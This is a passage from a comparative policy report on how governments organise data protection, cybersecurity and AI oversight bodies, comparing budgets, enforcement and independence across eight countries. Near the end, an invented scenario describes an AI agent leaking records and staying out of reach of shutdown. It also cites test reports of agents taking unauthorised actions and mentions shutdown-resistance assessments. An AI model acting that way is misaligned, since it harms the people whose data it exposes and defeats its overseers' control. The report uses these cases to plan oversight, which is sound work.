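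| **Mexico:** INAI (independent regulator) | Access rulings bound every branch; total data fines not published | $56 million | Constitutional | One of 33 authorities; more than 270 replaced them | 23 days for an average appeal; nearly 5 months without a quorum | Congress abolished it in 2024 |

The speed column has the least information because governments publish the deadlines they set for companies but rarely publish how long their own officials took to act.

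Most of these bodies are also weakest against their own governments, a problem found in other countries too. *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face*, by Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson, draws on a 2021 meeting of African and Latin American regulators and eight interviews. One African regulator said that banks and insurers were complying well with a new duty to register but that government offices lagged behind, perhaps because they did not know the law. The speakers are anonymous, so they were probably franker, but no one can check their accounts.

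Several regulators at the meeting said building a register of organisations that handle data had overwhelmed their staff and taken time from enforcement. Nigeria's commission, which has tens of thousands of filings, may face the same problem. Chile picked about 1,150 institutions that matter most and gave them the heaviest duties, which is a more realistic start for a small office.

### Which acts fastest

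Brazil's order against Meta is the fastest decisive act on record by any of the eight bodies. The agency moved quickly because it had the power to act before hearing the company. Its independence does not explain the speed, since its ordinary cases are slow. Other data protection authorities have used similar powers. IAPP lists Kenya's 2023 suspension of Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to identify them, and Morocco's seven-month ban on facial recognition in 2019, which the country later extended.

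A lead agency should respond fastest in a crisis because it receives reports directly and can give orders itself. Chile and Malaysia set the shortest reporting deadlines of the eight cases, but neither publishes how fast its agency responds, so the advantage is unconfirmed.

Committees and ministries can gather help quickly after something goes wrong, as the response at India's AIIMS hospital showed, but they need legal power to make an operator prepare beforehand.

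Vacancies can disrupt a board more than an office with a single commissioner. Mexico's institute could not decide appeals for months because the Senate left seats empty, whereas Kenya replaced its only commissioner within about two weeks. However, one person is easier to pressure than seven.

### Which gets money and staff

Independent regulators have the largest published budgets and staffs, partly because they have to answer thousands of complaints or appeals. Chile's lead agency is much smaller, and India's task force has no staff of its own.

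Nigeria and Kenya both created a commissioner by statute, but Kenya's office received hundreds of millions of shillings a year while Nigeria's commission reportedly had no funding in 2024. The most likely explanation is that Kenya's Treasury pays through one ministry, whereas Nigeria's law divided the start-up grant among three sources. Each of the three could wait for the others, and the technology agency that had just lost the work had little reason to hurry. Nigeria's government may also have had other priorities.

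Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson cite 2018 figures in which the median data protection authority had a budget of 500,000 dollars and 14 staff in Africa, 400,000 dollars and 13 staff in Latin America, and 58 million dollars and 647 staff in North America. Kenya's budget of 6.7 million dollars is far above the African median, even allowing for inflation and several years of growth. A poor country that sets up a new authority should plan for about 14 staff and give it duties that a staff of that size can carry out.

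Two of the regulators quoted described starting small. One began with five appointees, about 3.5 million dollars and no staff. The five visited similar bodies in Canada, Britain and Germany and designed the organisation themselves because they could not afford consultants. It eventually grew to 80 people. Another had 35 approved posts but only about three people on longer contracts. The number of approved posts is a poor guide to capacity, as Brazil's 200 unfilled career posts also suggest.

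Putting a regulator inside a larger body can help or hurt it. One interviewee said that the parent organisation had protected the authority from serious cuts in its early years and during the pandemic. Another said that officials looked at the parent's budget as a whole and left too little for data protection. How well Indonesia's plan to start its agency with the ministry's staff works could therefore depend on who is minister.

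Few authorities can avoid this dependence by earning their own money. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?*, a June 2023 count of 36 states, found that 22 authorities could raise revenue or accept outside funds and 24 drew on the state budget. Kenya's office can charge fees, but fees and penalties brought in only about 6% of its 2024/25 budget.

Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026) proposes that overburdened authorities let sector regulators do more of the work. South Africa's Information Regulator, for instance, has issued codes of conduct that the banking and credit bureau associations drafted. Malaysia's sector leads apply the same idea to cybersecurity. Cenfri is a research group that specialises in finance, and its best examples come from finance, where regulators tend to be strongest. A health ministry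 with no spare inspectors could not take on the extra work.

### Which survives a change of government

Brazil and Mexico both had independent regulators. Brazil's survived despite having weaker legal protection, mainly because Mexico's governing coalition wanted to abolish its regulator and had the votes. Mexico's regulator had also made itself useful mostly to journalists and campaigners, while Brazil's had made itself useful to a president and Congress who wanted children protected online.

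Chile's lead agency kept its law and budget through its first change of president, and Kenya's commissioner kept her job through her first change of president. Many African states don't clearly protect the head of an authority from removal. Data Protection Africa found clear safeguards in 11 of the 36 states, none in another 11, and ambiguous rules in the remaining 14.

Bodies without a statute can disappear even without a change of government. Malaysia's National AI Office lasted less than two years before ministers moved its functions to a company, and a one-page memorandum could end India's group.

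### Which settles disputes between ministries

An independent regulator can rule against a ministry but has no authority to settle a dispute between two of them. Malaysia and Kenya have arbiters for such disputes over cybersecurity, and Nigeria's bill would add one for digital matters. There is no published example of any of these arrangements resolving a dispute, so they may work without publicity or may not work at all.

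India and Kenya both use task forces, but Kenya's is stronger because it has a statute and its own powers. Kenya's committee also has an easier subject, since security chiefs have fewer reasons to disagree about criminals than ministries have about AI and jobs.

Malaysia's lead agency relies on an arbiter to handle disagreements, while Chile's relies on a 30-day limit for sector regulators' comments. A time limit is free and doesn't require a busy head of government's attention. It helps when a regulator doesn't respond, but not when one responds on time and disputes the agency's jurisdiction.

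National AIDS commissions are the best-studied inter-ministerial bodies in poor countries, and their record is discouraging. *Institutionalising an Emergency Response* (Putzel, 2003) describes Uganda's experience. President Yoweri Museveni chaired monthly meetings of a national committee from 1987 to 1990 while the health ministry ran the programme. A commission that included eleven cabinet ministers followed in 1992, but it had an unclear mandate, struggled to reach a quorum, and was back under the health ministry by 1997. The government revived it in 1999 under pressure from the World Bank, and ministries fought over the money. *The global fight against AIDS* (Putzel, 2004) concluded from Uganda, Senegal and Malawi that such commissions had not worked well and might have weakened health services. *Committing to Results* (2005), the World Bank's evaluation of its own AIDS lending, found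 that two-thirds of the first 24 projects under its programme for Africa supported ten or more ministries, many with no obvious expertise, which made coordination harder. It also credited the programme with raising political commitment, and suggested separate bodies, where appropriate, for rallying support and for running programmes. *Experiences and critical reflections of multi-stakeholder governance processes* (Dickinson, 2014) found that the commissions could not compel anyone to coordinate, although most had a statute and sat under the president or prime minister.

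Placing a body under the head of government is therefore not enough. Both Ugandan bodies came under the president, but Museveni chaired the first every month, while the second had to bring eleven ministers together. The value of Malaysia's committee will likewise depend on how often the prime minister calls a meeting.

### Does formal independence predict enforcement?

Many countries have data protection laws, fewer have authorities to enforce them, and fewer still have authorities that visibly do so. allAfrica's *Africa Making Great Impact in Data Protection, Regulation* (2025), citing a study by the payments company Yellow Card, reports that 39 of Africa's 55 states had data protection laws and 34 had authorities by March 2025. IAPP counts 33 authorities for the same number of laws.

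Indonesia's four-year wait for a data protection authority looks fairly ordinary next to the longer waits in some African countries. Babalola and Sesan (2021), in *Data Protection Authorities in Africa*, record that Cape Verde passed the continent's first data protection law in 2001 and appointed its first commissioners in 2015. Angola passed its law in 2011, and its authority's members took office in 2019. Lesotho also legislated in 2011 and, according to Cenfri, still had no commission in March 2026.

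Many of the existing authorities lack independence in law. Data Protection Africa judged that only 16 of the 36 states it assessed had given their authorities a structure separate from other public bodies. Abdulrauf's *Independence of data protection authorities in Africa* classifies the English-speaking countries' laws by how fully they protect independence. It rates South Africa's law "robust" and Kenya's "moderate". Ghana's is "minimalist" because the president appoints the whole board and a minister can give it policy directives. Uganda's ranks lowest because it makes no provision for independence.

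South Africa's regulator has more formal independence than Ghana's but is not well ahead of it in enforcement. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson name both countries among those in Africa that have actively pursued companies. Ghana also set up a fast-track court for offenders, though its largest fine was only about 10,500 dollars. South Africa's regulator had a budget of 27 million rand in 2018/19 (about 2 million dollars at the time), and Abdulrauf notes that it complained of having no permanent office. It was still reporting severe staff shortages in 2026, according to Cenfri.

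Two countries are too few to show whether formal independence predicts enforcement, and no known cross-country study tests this. Abdulrauf treats the link between independence and effectiveness as settled, but compares only statutes and leaves practice to later research. The basic data for a test are also missing. Babalola and Sesan found that African authorities had published little or nothing about their investigations and decisions. Both men have campaigned for better-funded regulators, Babalola by suing Nigeria's government, but their complaint about missing records is easy to check and matches the gaps in the eight cases.

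In a rough comparison of the eight cases, independence seems to matter most when the regulator has to rule against the state. Mexico's institute had the strongest protection but left little evidence of action against companies, while Brazil and Kenya, with weaker protection, have longer public records of such action. A minister loses little when a regulator fines a nightclub or a foreign company, so even a regulator that answers to the minister can usually do it. In appeals against public offices, however, applicants' success rate in Mexico collapsed after the institute closed.

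In Mexico, though, the government had become less willing to answer requests even before it closed the institute. The fall in successful appeals reflects both changes, which weakens the comparison.

### Income, politics, donors and trade

Richer countries tend to have larger authorities, as the gap between the African and North American medians suggests, but income is a weaker guide to whether a country has a working one. Indonesia's income per head is about twice Kenya's, yet of the two only Kenya has a working regulator. Mexico is richer than either and closed its own. Income probably matters more through its effect on the institutions around a regulator, such as the courts and sector regulators that Chile's agency relies on. It also affects whether trained staff stay, since regulators in poor countries lose people to foreign employers as well as to local companies.

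Political backing explains more. Argentina's Congress passed a data protection law in 2000 under which the president would appoint the regulator with the Senate's approval. The president vetoed that clause, citing the budget, and a year later the office became part of the justice ministry, whose minister could dismiss its head like any other employee. Reform came only in 2017. Eduardo Bertoni, who ran the authority from 2016 to 2020, describes these events in a foreword to the report by Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson. The same law set the maximum fine at 100,000 pesos, then worth 100,000 dollars. By the time Bertoni wrote, inflation had reduced it to about 500 dollars. Chile links its fines to inflation, so they keep their value.

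Political backing is hard to test as an explanation because it is easy to infer from a regulator's success. The time a government takes to appoint someone after passing a law is a fairer measure, because it comes before the regulator has done anything. Kenya took about a year, Brazil a little over two, and Indonesia has taken more than four. These delays fit the countries' records reasonably well. Nigeria is an exception because its commission replaced an existing bureau immediately but then went without money.

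The World Bank's evaluators found that commitment from top leaders was necessary for AIDS programmes but not sufficient, and that projects had often overestimated it. Backing also lasts longer when it is for a programme rather than for one leader. When an opposition candidate first won Senegal's presidency, in 2000, he kept the whole AIDS team. Putzel points out that the team's head had never joined a political party.

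Donor money has had opposite effects in different places. An African policy actor quoted by Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson described laws that outsiders write, governments pass to receive aid, and nobody has a budget to enforce. In Senegal, donor requirements disrupted an AIDS committee that had run well under the health ministry for over a decade. In December 2001 the government created a new council under the prime minister, apparently in haste, because the World Bank required such a body and was due to consider Senegal's project in January. Ministries that had cooperated began to compete for funds. Putzel's account relies partly on people who had run the old committee and had reason to resent the new one, but donor officials told him much the same.

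*The Global Fund*, a study based on 137 interviews in four African countries, found that members of the national committees formed to apply for Global Fund grants were often ineffective at representing their constituencies. UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, reported that in 2004 the AIDS commission had no formal link to the national poverty reduction strategy in 44% of the African countries surveyed. These strategies guided public spending, so a commission without a link to them had little influence over it.

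Chile also borrowed from a development bank, and its agency is working. This is probably because Chile's Congress decided what kind of agency it wanted before the country borrowed, whereas in Senegal the promise of money determined the design.

Pressure from trading partners best explains why so many countries have similar data protection laws. The European Union lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, so other governments have a strong reason to copy its rules. Cenfri adds that a protocol to the African free trade agreement now obliges member states to have a general data protection law. But trade pressure does not ensure that the regulator works. The EU accepted Argentina's protection as adequate while the justice minister could still dismiss the regulator. Trade pressure also cannot explain why the eight countries differ so much, since all of them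 want to trade data with Europe.

Comparing two bodies in the same country removes most of these rival explanations. India's IT ministry houses both the national computer emergency team, which has used its legal powers, and the AI group, which has no legal powers and no published decisions. Age accounts for some of the difference, because the emergency team is about two decades old and the AI group is eight months old.

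Nigeria's two fines on Meta can also be compared, but the comparison is less useful because it is not known whether money or the strength of the case decided which fine survived.

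## How far the evidence applies to AI

Most of the evidence so far concerns cyberattacks, personal data and requests for government documents. It applies to AI only where the work is similar, and some parts of AI safety oversight are much more similar than others.

### What carries over

Incident reporting carries over best to AI. A hospital clerk who finds the wrong allergies in a patient's record has to work out what has gone wrong, whom to tell and how soon, just as a clerk whose screen shows a ransom note does. Chile's reporting form can be filed without stating the cause, and Malaysia's law requires a company to notify the central agency and its sector lead at the same time. Both ideas would suit AI. The definition of an incident would need the most work, since some cybersecurity laws are written for cases where somebody broke in.

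Like other regulators that work across industries, an AI authority will have to deal with the central bank, the health ministry and the telecoms regulator, which will have their usual reasons to resist. Specialists are scarce in all three fields. Kenya's data commissioner already struggles to keep staff whom companies want, and people who can test an AI model are probably harder to keep than people who can audit a privacy policy.

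### What is new

The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, so other governments must oversee companies that they "cannot license or tax" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). When a cybersecurity agency tells a power company to change its passwords, the company can do so the same afternoon, but a bank ordered to repair a foreign model cannot comply, because only the developer can change it. The bank can only stop using the model, and it may no longer employ the people who did the work before the model took it over.

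Training also determines much of what a model can do before any local customer sees it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can make them, and the images can then appear in any country where people use the model. An inspector at a hospital that uses the model only to summarise notes would not discover this ability. Cybersecurity and data protection inspectors mostly examine how one organisation uses a system, so their experience helps little here.

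AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, leave officials less time to intervene. Prabhakar and colleagues note that an agent can complete several steps and change an outside system before a person reviews the result. Existing policies often don't address who may authorise or interrupt it. Brazil's regulator averaged 609 days on penalty cases in 2024, and a process that slow would be useless against an agent that is still running.

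Few states can test models themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators using public documents. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety audits, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

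Reporting oddly trails testing, even though a reporting form costs far less than a laboratory. Thirteen of the 24 countries are rich and only three are in the two lowest income groups, so the figures probably make the world as a whole look better than it is, although a government that tests models in secret would score badly. Even so, the result suggests that many governments could make progress on reporting while they wait for testers.

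### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

Schwab and colleagues examined what governments without a leading AI developer have done about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task. Their sample covers the European Union and 19 countries, including Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but not Malaysia, Indonesia or Mexico.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. They extracted every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning uses or abilities, or reporting serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing on one of these subjects, they recorded an absence. An AI model proposed much of the coding, the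 researchers checked it against the original texts, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22%) were in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil had 44 of them. Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had no binding provisions. Yet the bills pending in those three countries and Brazil are among the most demanding texts in the sample, while several richer countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary measures.

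The documents list 144 public bodies with some role in AI. Of these, 113, or almost four in five, existed before they took on that role, and 29 of the 113 still have no formal AI mandate. Ministries and sector regulators make up the largest groups. The researchers class only nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators, though five of these are institutes without enforcement powers, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia. Of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and Kenya's proposed commissioner, which exists only in a bill.

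Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI models, only six are binding, and 90 allow organisations to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a testing body, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes to them.

The researchers found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, but only three set both a deadline and a penalty. Nobody in the twenty jurisdictions has a duty to combine reports from different companies or compare them across models. The common cause of the surname errors could therefore go unnoticed even if every user reported them correctly.

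Schwab and colleagues interpret this as agreement on which subjects to cover but disagreement on how much legal force the rules should have. They hypothesize that governments rely on existing institutions because those institutions already have power over the firms involved. A bank, for example, takes its supervisor's guidance seriously because it will have to deal with the supervisor again. The drawback of relying on existing institutions is that a bank's duty to report may cover data breaches, outages and suspicious payments but not a model failure that causes none of these. Schwab and colleagues also argue that a single state could give test results legal consequences without waiting for a treaty.

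The study covers what documents require, which can differ from practice. Japan has no binding provisions in the data, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The sample was chosen deliberately, so its percentages don't represent the world as a whole. The researchers acknowledge that their definitions favour the EU because they draw on European, OECD and G7 texts. The study also contradicts itself on an important point. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its findings say that South Korea does.

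The data exclude general law, which matters more for the eight countries. The binding provisions recorded for Brazil concern courts, elections and crime. They do not include the data protection law that the ANPD used to stop Meta's AI training, because that law is not about general-purpose AI. Chile scores zero on binding law even though its cybersecurity agency can give orders to hospitals and ministries. The 22% figure therefore understates what governments can already do about an AI product.

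The eight cases are more relevant if almost four in five bodies with an AI role are older institutions. The past budgets, caseloads and failures of such bodies are then a reasonable guide to how they will handle AI, at least where the work is similar.

### Two plans for seven new bodies

South Africa considered building more institutions than any of the eight countries. In April 2026 the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) went out for public comment. The news site TechCentral listed seven proposed bodies:

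- a national AI commission or office to coordinate policy;
- an ethics board;
- a regulatory authority to audit systems and issue certificates;
- an ombudsperson for people who want to challenge an AI decision;
- a safety institute;
- a monitoring centre that would itself use AI;
- an insurance fund for victims when liability is hard to establish.

The department would also run a forum of existing regulators, including the central bank, the competition commission and the data protection authority. The draft thus combined a coordinating body, a new regulator and a task force.

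Six weeks earlier, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the same department had described a simpler plan to parliament, in which existing authorities would share the work and there would be no single AI regulator. The two accounts are consistent if the new authority only audits and certifies while the others enforce. But then somebody would have to decide what happens when the authority refuses to certify a lending model that the central bank accepts.

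The timetable was also unrealistic. The department planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft appeared. It would design the institutions and find money for them the following year, but it gave no budget for any of them.

The plan instead collapsed because journalists at News24 discovered that the draft cited academic articles that did not exist. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put the share of invented academic references at 10% or more. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication, and said publicly that the most plausible explanation was unchecked AI-generated citations. The draft had already passed every group of senior officials that reviews policy across departments, and then the cabinet.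 Apparently none of them had checked its sources, so broad agreement between ministries did not guarantee scrutiny.

According to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026), a new draft of the country's AI policy is due before cabinet by March 2027, and the public will comment only after that. In November, officials working on the policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief its members, while the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI law (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*, 2026).

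Bangladesh's AI policy, also from early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies as well, along with an oversight committee that would have some of a court's powers. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) write that such bodies usually begin with officials on loan from ministries. They expect that the planned data authority would probably open with about a dozen people from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning. Both are former Bangladeshi civil servants, so they know the system well, but their article is an opinion piece, not a study.

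Budgets reported earlier give a rough idea of what seven bodies would cost each year.

| If each body resembled | Cost of seven | Staff of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's cybersecurity agency ($4.6 million, 44 people) | $32 million | About 310 |
| Kenya's data commissioner ($6.7 million, about 100 people) | $47 million | About 700 |
| The median African data protection authority in 2018 ($500,000, 14 people) | $3.5 million | About 100 |

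An ethics board would cost less than these figures, and an insurance fund would need capital in addition to them. Salaries in Bangladesh are lower than in Chile, although good model testers can find work abroad. Neither Chile's agency nor Kenya's office tests AI models, so the figures in the first two rows may be too low for a safety institute.

South Africa could probably afford 32 to 47 million dollars a year, since Mexico spent 56 million on a single regulator. Poorer countries would find it much harder. Rwanda estimated that its whole AI policy would cost 76.5 million dollars over five years, about 15 million a year, and had raised 1.2 million by 2023, according to Chowdhury and Das. Its proposed AI office has not opened. If Bangladesh created all seven bodies anyway, they would probably be closer to the last row of the table, with about 14 people each.

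Even with enough money, the shortage of people would be serious. A country with twenty model specialists could give each body about three, and each would also need its own head, lawyers, accountants and computers. Bodies with overlapping mandates would also spend part of their time negotiating with one another.

There is a good case for separating these functions. An ombudsperson can criticise a regulator more freely from outside it, and a tester who doesn't promote AI companies has less reason to excuse them. But governments can get much of this benefit from existing institutions. South Africa's human rights commission, for example, could hear some complaints about AI decisions. Chowdhury and Das recommend creating one well-funded regulator with real authority and starting in two or three sectors. Experience in Kenya and Nigeria supports this approach, since both countries struggled to fully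 fund even one new commission.

Australia, which is much richer than any of the eight countries, announced an AI safety regulator in November 2026. It already had a safety institute without enforcement powers. Its choice is a poor guide for Bangladesh because a rich state can add a body with less risk of depriving existing ones of resources.

### One leak under four models

Suppose a bank, a telecoms firm and a hospital in one country all use a foreign developer's AI agent to answer customers' questions, and each has given it a login to its records. After an update, the agent starts copying records to a public file-sharing site. The three organisations close their accounts with the developer, but copies of the agent on the developer's servers keep publishing the records they have already collected, and some still have working logins. It is night where the developer is based, and nobody there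 answers.

This case is invented, but Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers described agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

Only the developer can shut the agent down completely. The users can limit the damage by changing every password and disconnecting their databases, though the hospital would then have to work on paper. Network operators could block the developer's servers, but this would also cut off its other customers in the country.

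Under a lead-agency system like Chile's, the hospital, the telecoms firm and the bank must all alert the cybersecurity agency within three hours, because the leak affects systems that hold personal data. The alerts arrive on one platform, so an attentive official could see within hours that they name the same product. The agency can order the hospital and the telecoms firm to disconnect it. In an emergency, it can also act on the bank first and inform the financial regulator afterwards. Blocking traffic takes longer, because the agency may restrict the use of a network only jointly with the sector's own authority. The response is then likely to stall if it depends on a developer abroad, because the agency can give the developer orders only if the developer has a local branch that the law covers.

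Malaysia's version could stall earlier because its law counts only unauthorised acts as incidents, and the hospital had given the agent permission to read the records. Lawyers could argue about whether that permission covered publishing them.

In a system like Indonesia's, the bank may report the leak to its own regulator and the hospital may report it to the health ministry, while the data agency that should receive all the breach reports doesn't exist yet. The communications ministry, which coordinates the response, might first hear of the leak from the press. It can advise the other ministries to disconnect the agent but cannot order them to. Its best option may be to order network operators to block the developer's servers, if national law allows it.

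No one is required to report anything to India's AI task force, and the health ministry has no seat on it. The three users would report to the national computer emergency team within six hours, and that team can issue binding directions. But it receives about 5,500 reports a day, so three with the same cause could easily go unnoticed. The task force would probably meet after the worst was over. It could still help by asking why all three had bought an agent they could not switch off.

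In a system like Brazil's, the leak of personal data gives an independent regulator power over all three users and the developer. The regulator might act faster than the six days it needed to stop Meta, but its order would work only if the developer feared losing the Brazilian market. A small company with few customers there might ignore it. If the agent then disrupted the telecoms network without touching personal data, the regulator would have no clear authority to continue.

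None of the four models gives officials direct control over a developer abroad, so a lot depends on what users demanded before they signed the contract. In the Australian state of New South Wales, government agencies must use an assessment that covers whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting. Schwab and colleagues found that only four of 136 provisions on evaluation concern this kind of test, and three of those four are from New South Wales. Japan's purchasing guideline requires officials to check a generative AI product before release and again after a major update. Such conditions bind only companies that sell to the state, but a central bank could ask the banks it supervises to impose similar ones on their suppliers.

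Governments can also draw on the powers of foreign regulators. Schwab and colleagues suggest sharing incident records with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers, test models, and restrict or withdraw them in Europe. A developer with European customers would have a strong reason to respond. But the arrangement would be too slow to help on the first night of a leak, and the AI Office, as the stronger partner, would set the priorities. It is also short of staff for its existing work.

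### Which body for which task

The table assigns each of the seven tasks of AI safety oversight to the kind of body the evidence favours. Enforcement has two rows because companies and government offices present different problems.

| Task | Body | Evidence | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A lead agency, using information from sector regulators | Chile chose 1,154 critical operators this way | That sector regulators can find out which models their industries use |
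| Testing | One small public institute, separate from the enforcers | None from the eight countries | All of it |
| Receiving reports | A lead agency, with a copy to the sector regulator | Chile's agency received hundreds of reports in its first year; Malaysia's law requires double notice | That officials would spot a common fault |
| Making rules | A lead agency for the minimum, sector regulators for the details | Malaysia's law lets the centre reject weak codes | That it does so in practice |
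| Enforcing rules against companies | Sector regulators, plus the data protection authority where personal data is involved | Orders in Brazil and Kenya | That weak health regulators could do what strong financial ones do |
| Enforcing rules against government offices | An independent regulator | Mexico's appeals before and after 2024; Brazil's decisions against public bodies | That results from documents and data extend to AI |
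| Responding in a crisis | A lead agency that can act first, with a named arbiter above it | Brazil's quick order to Meta; Indonesia's slow response in 2024 | That a lead agency would be faster, since Chile and Malaysia don't publish response times |
| Dealing with foreign developers | The body that can close the market, backed by other states | Meta's concessions in Brazil and its fine in Nigeria | That developers with little local business would respond |

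The evidence is weakest for testing. Britain's institute can test models because companies volunteer them, and companies might stop if its findings led directly to fines. A government could keep its testing institute separate from the enforcing authority but require it to pass on serious findings. The authority would then have to act or explain its refusal within a fixed time, much as Chile's sector regulators have 30 days to comment on a new rule. A country with very few specialists could join other states' tests before building its own laboratory. Kenya already belongs to the international network through which safety institutes run joint exercises.

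The case for leaving enforcement against companies to sector regulators is strongest in finance. Schwab and colleagues examined five AI documents for the financial sector, none of them a statute, and judged 15 of the 21 provisions enforceable because the regulators behind them already supervise the firms. Across all sectors, however, only four of 97 provisions deal with evaluating the model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Sector regulators can therefore make a bank use AI more carefully, but another body has to evaluate the models it buys.

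Products without a sector regulator, such as the children's chatbots that Malaysia's government is studying, need a default authority. Brazil's pending legislation would give that role to the data protection authority. Without a default, each existing regulator could reasonably conclude that a chatbot was another regulator's responsibility.

Coordinating ministries and task forces have smaller roles in this division. A ministry can promote AI, represent the country in negotiations and propose laws, and a task force can agree on shared forms and definitions. Neither is well suited to hold the power to stop a system, because the ministry may want the product to succeed and the task force may not meet in time.
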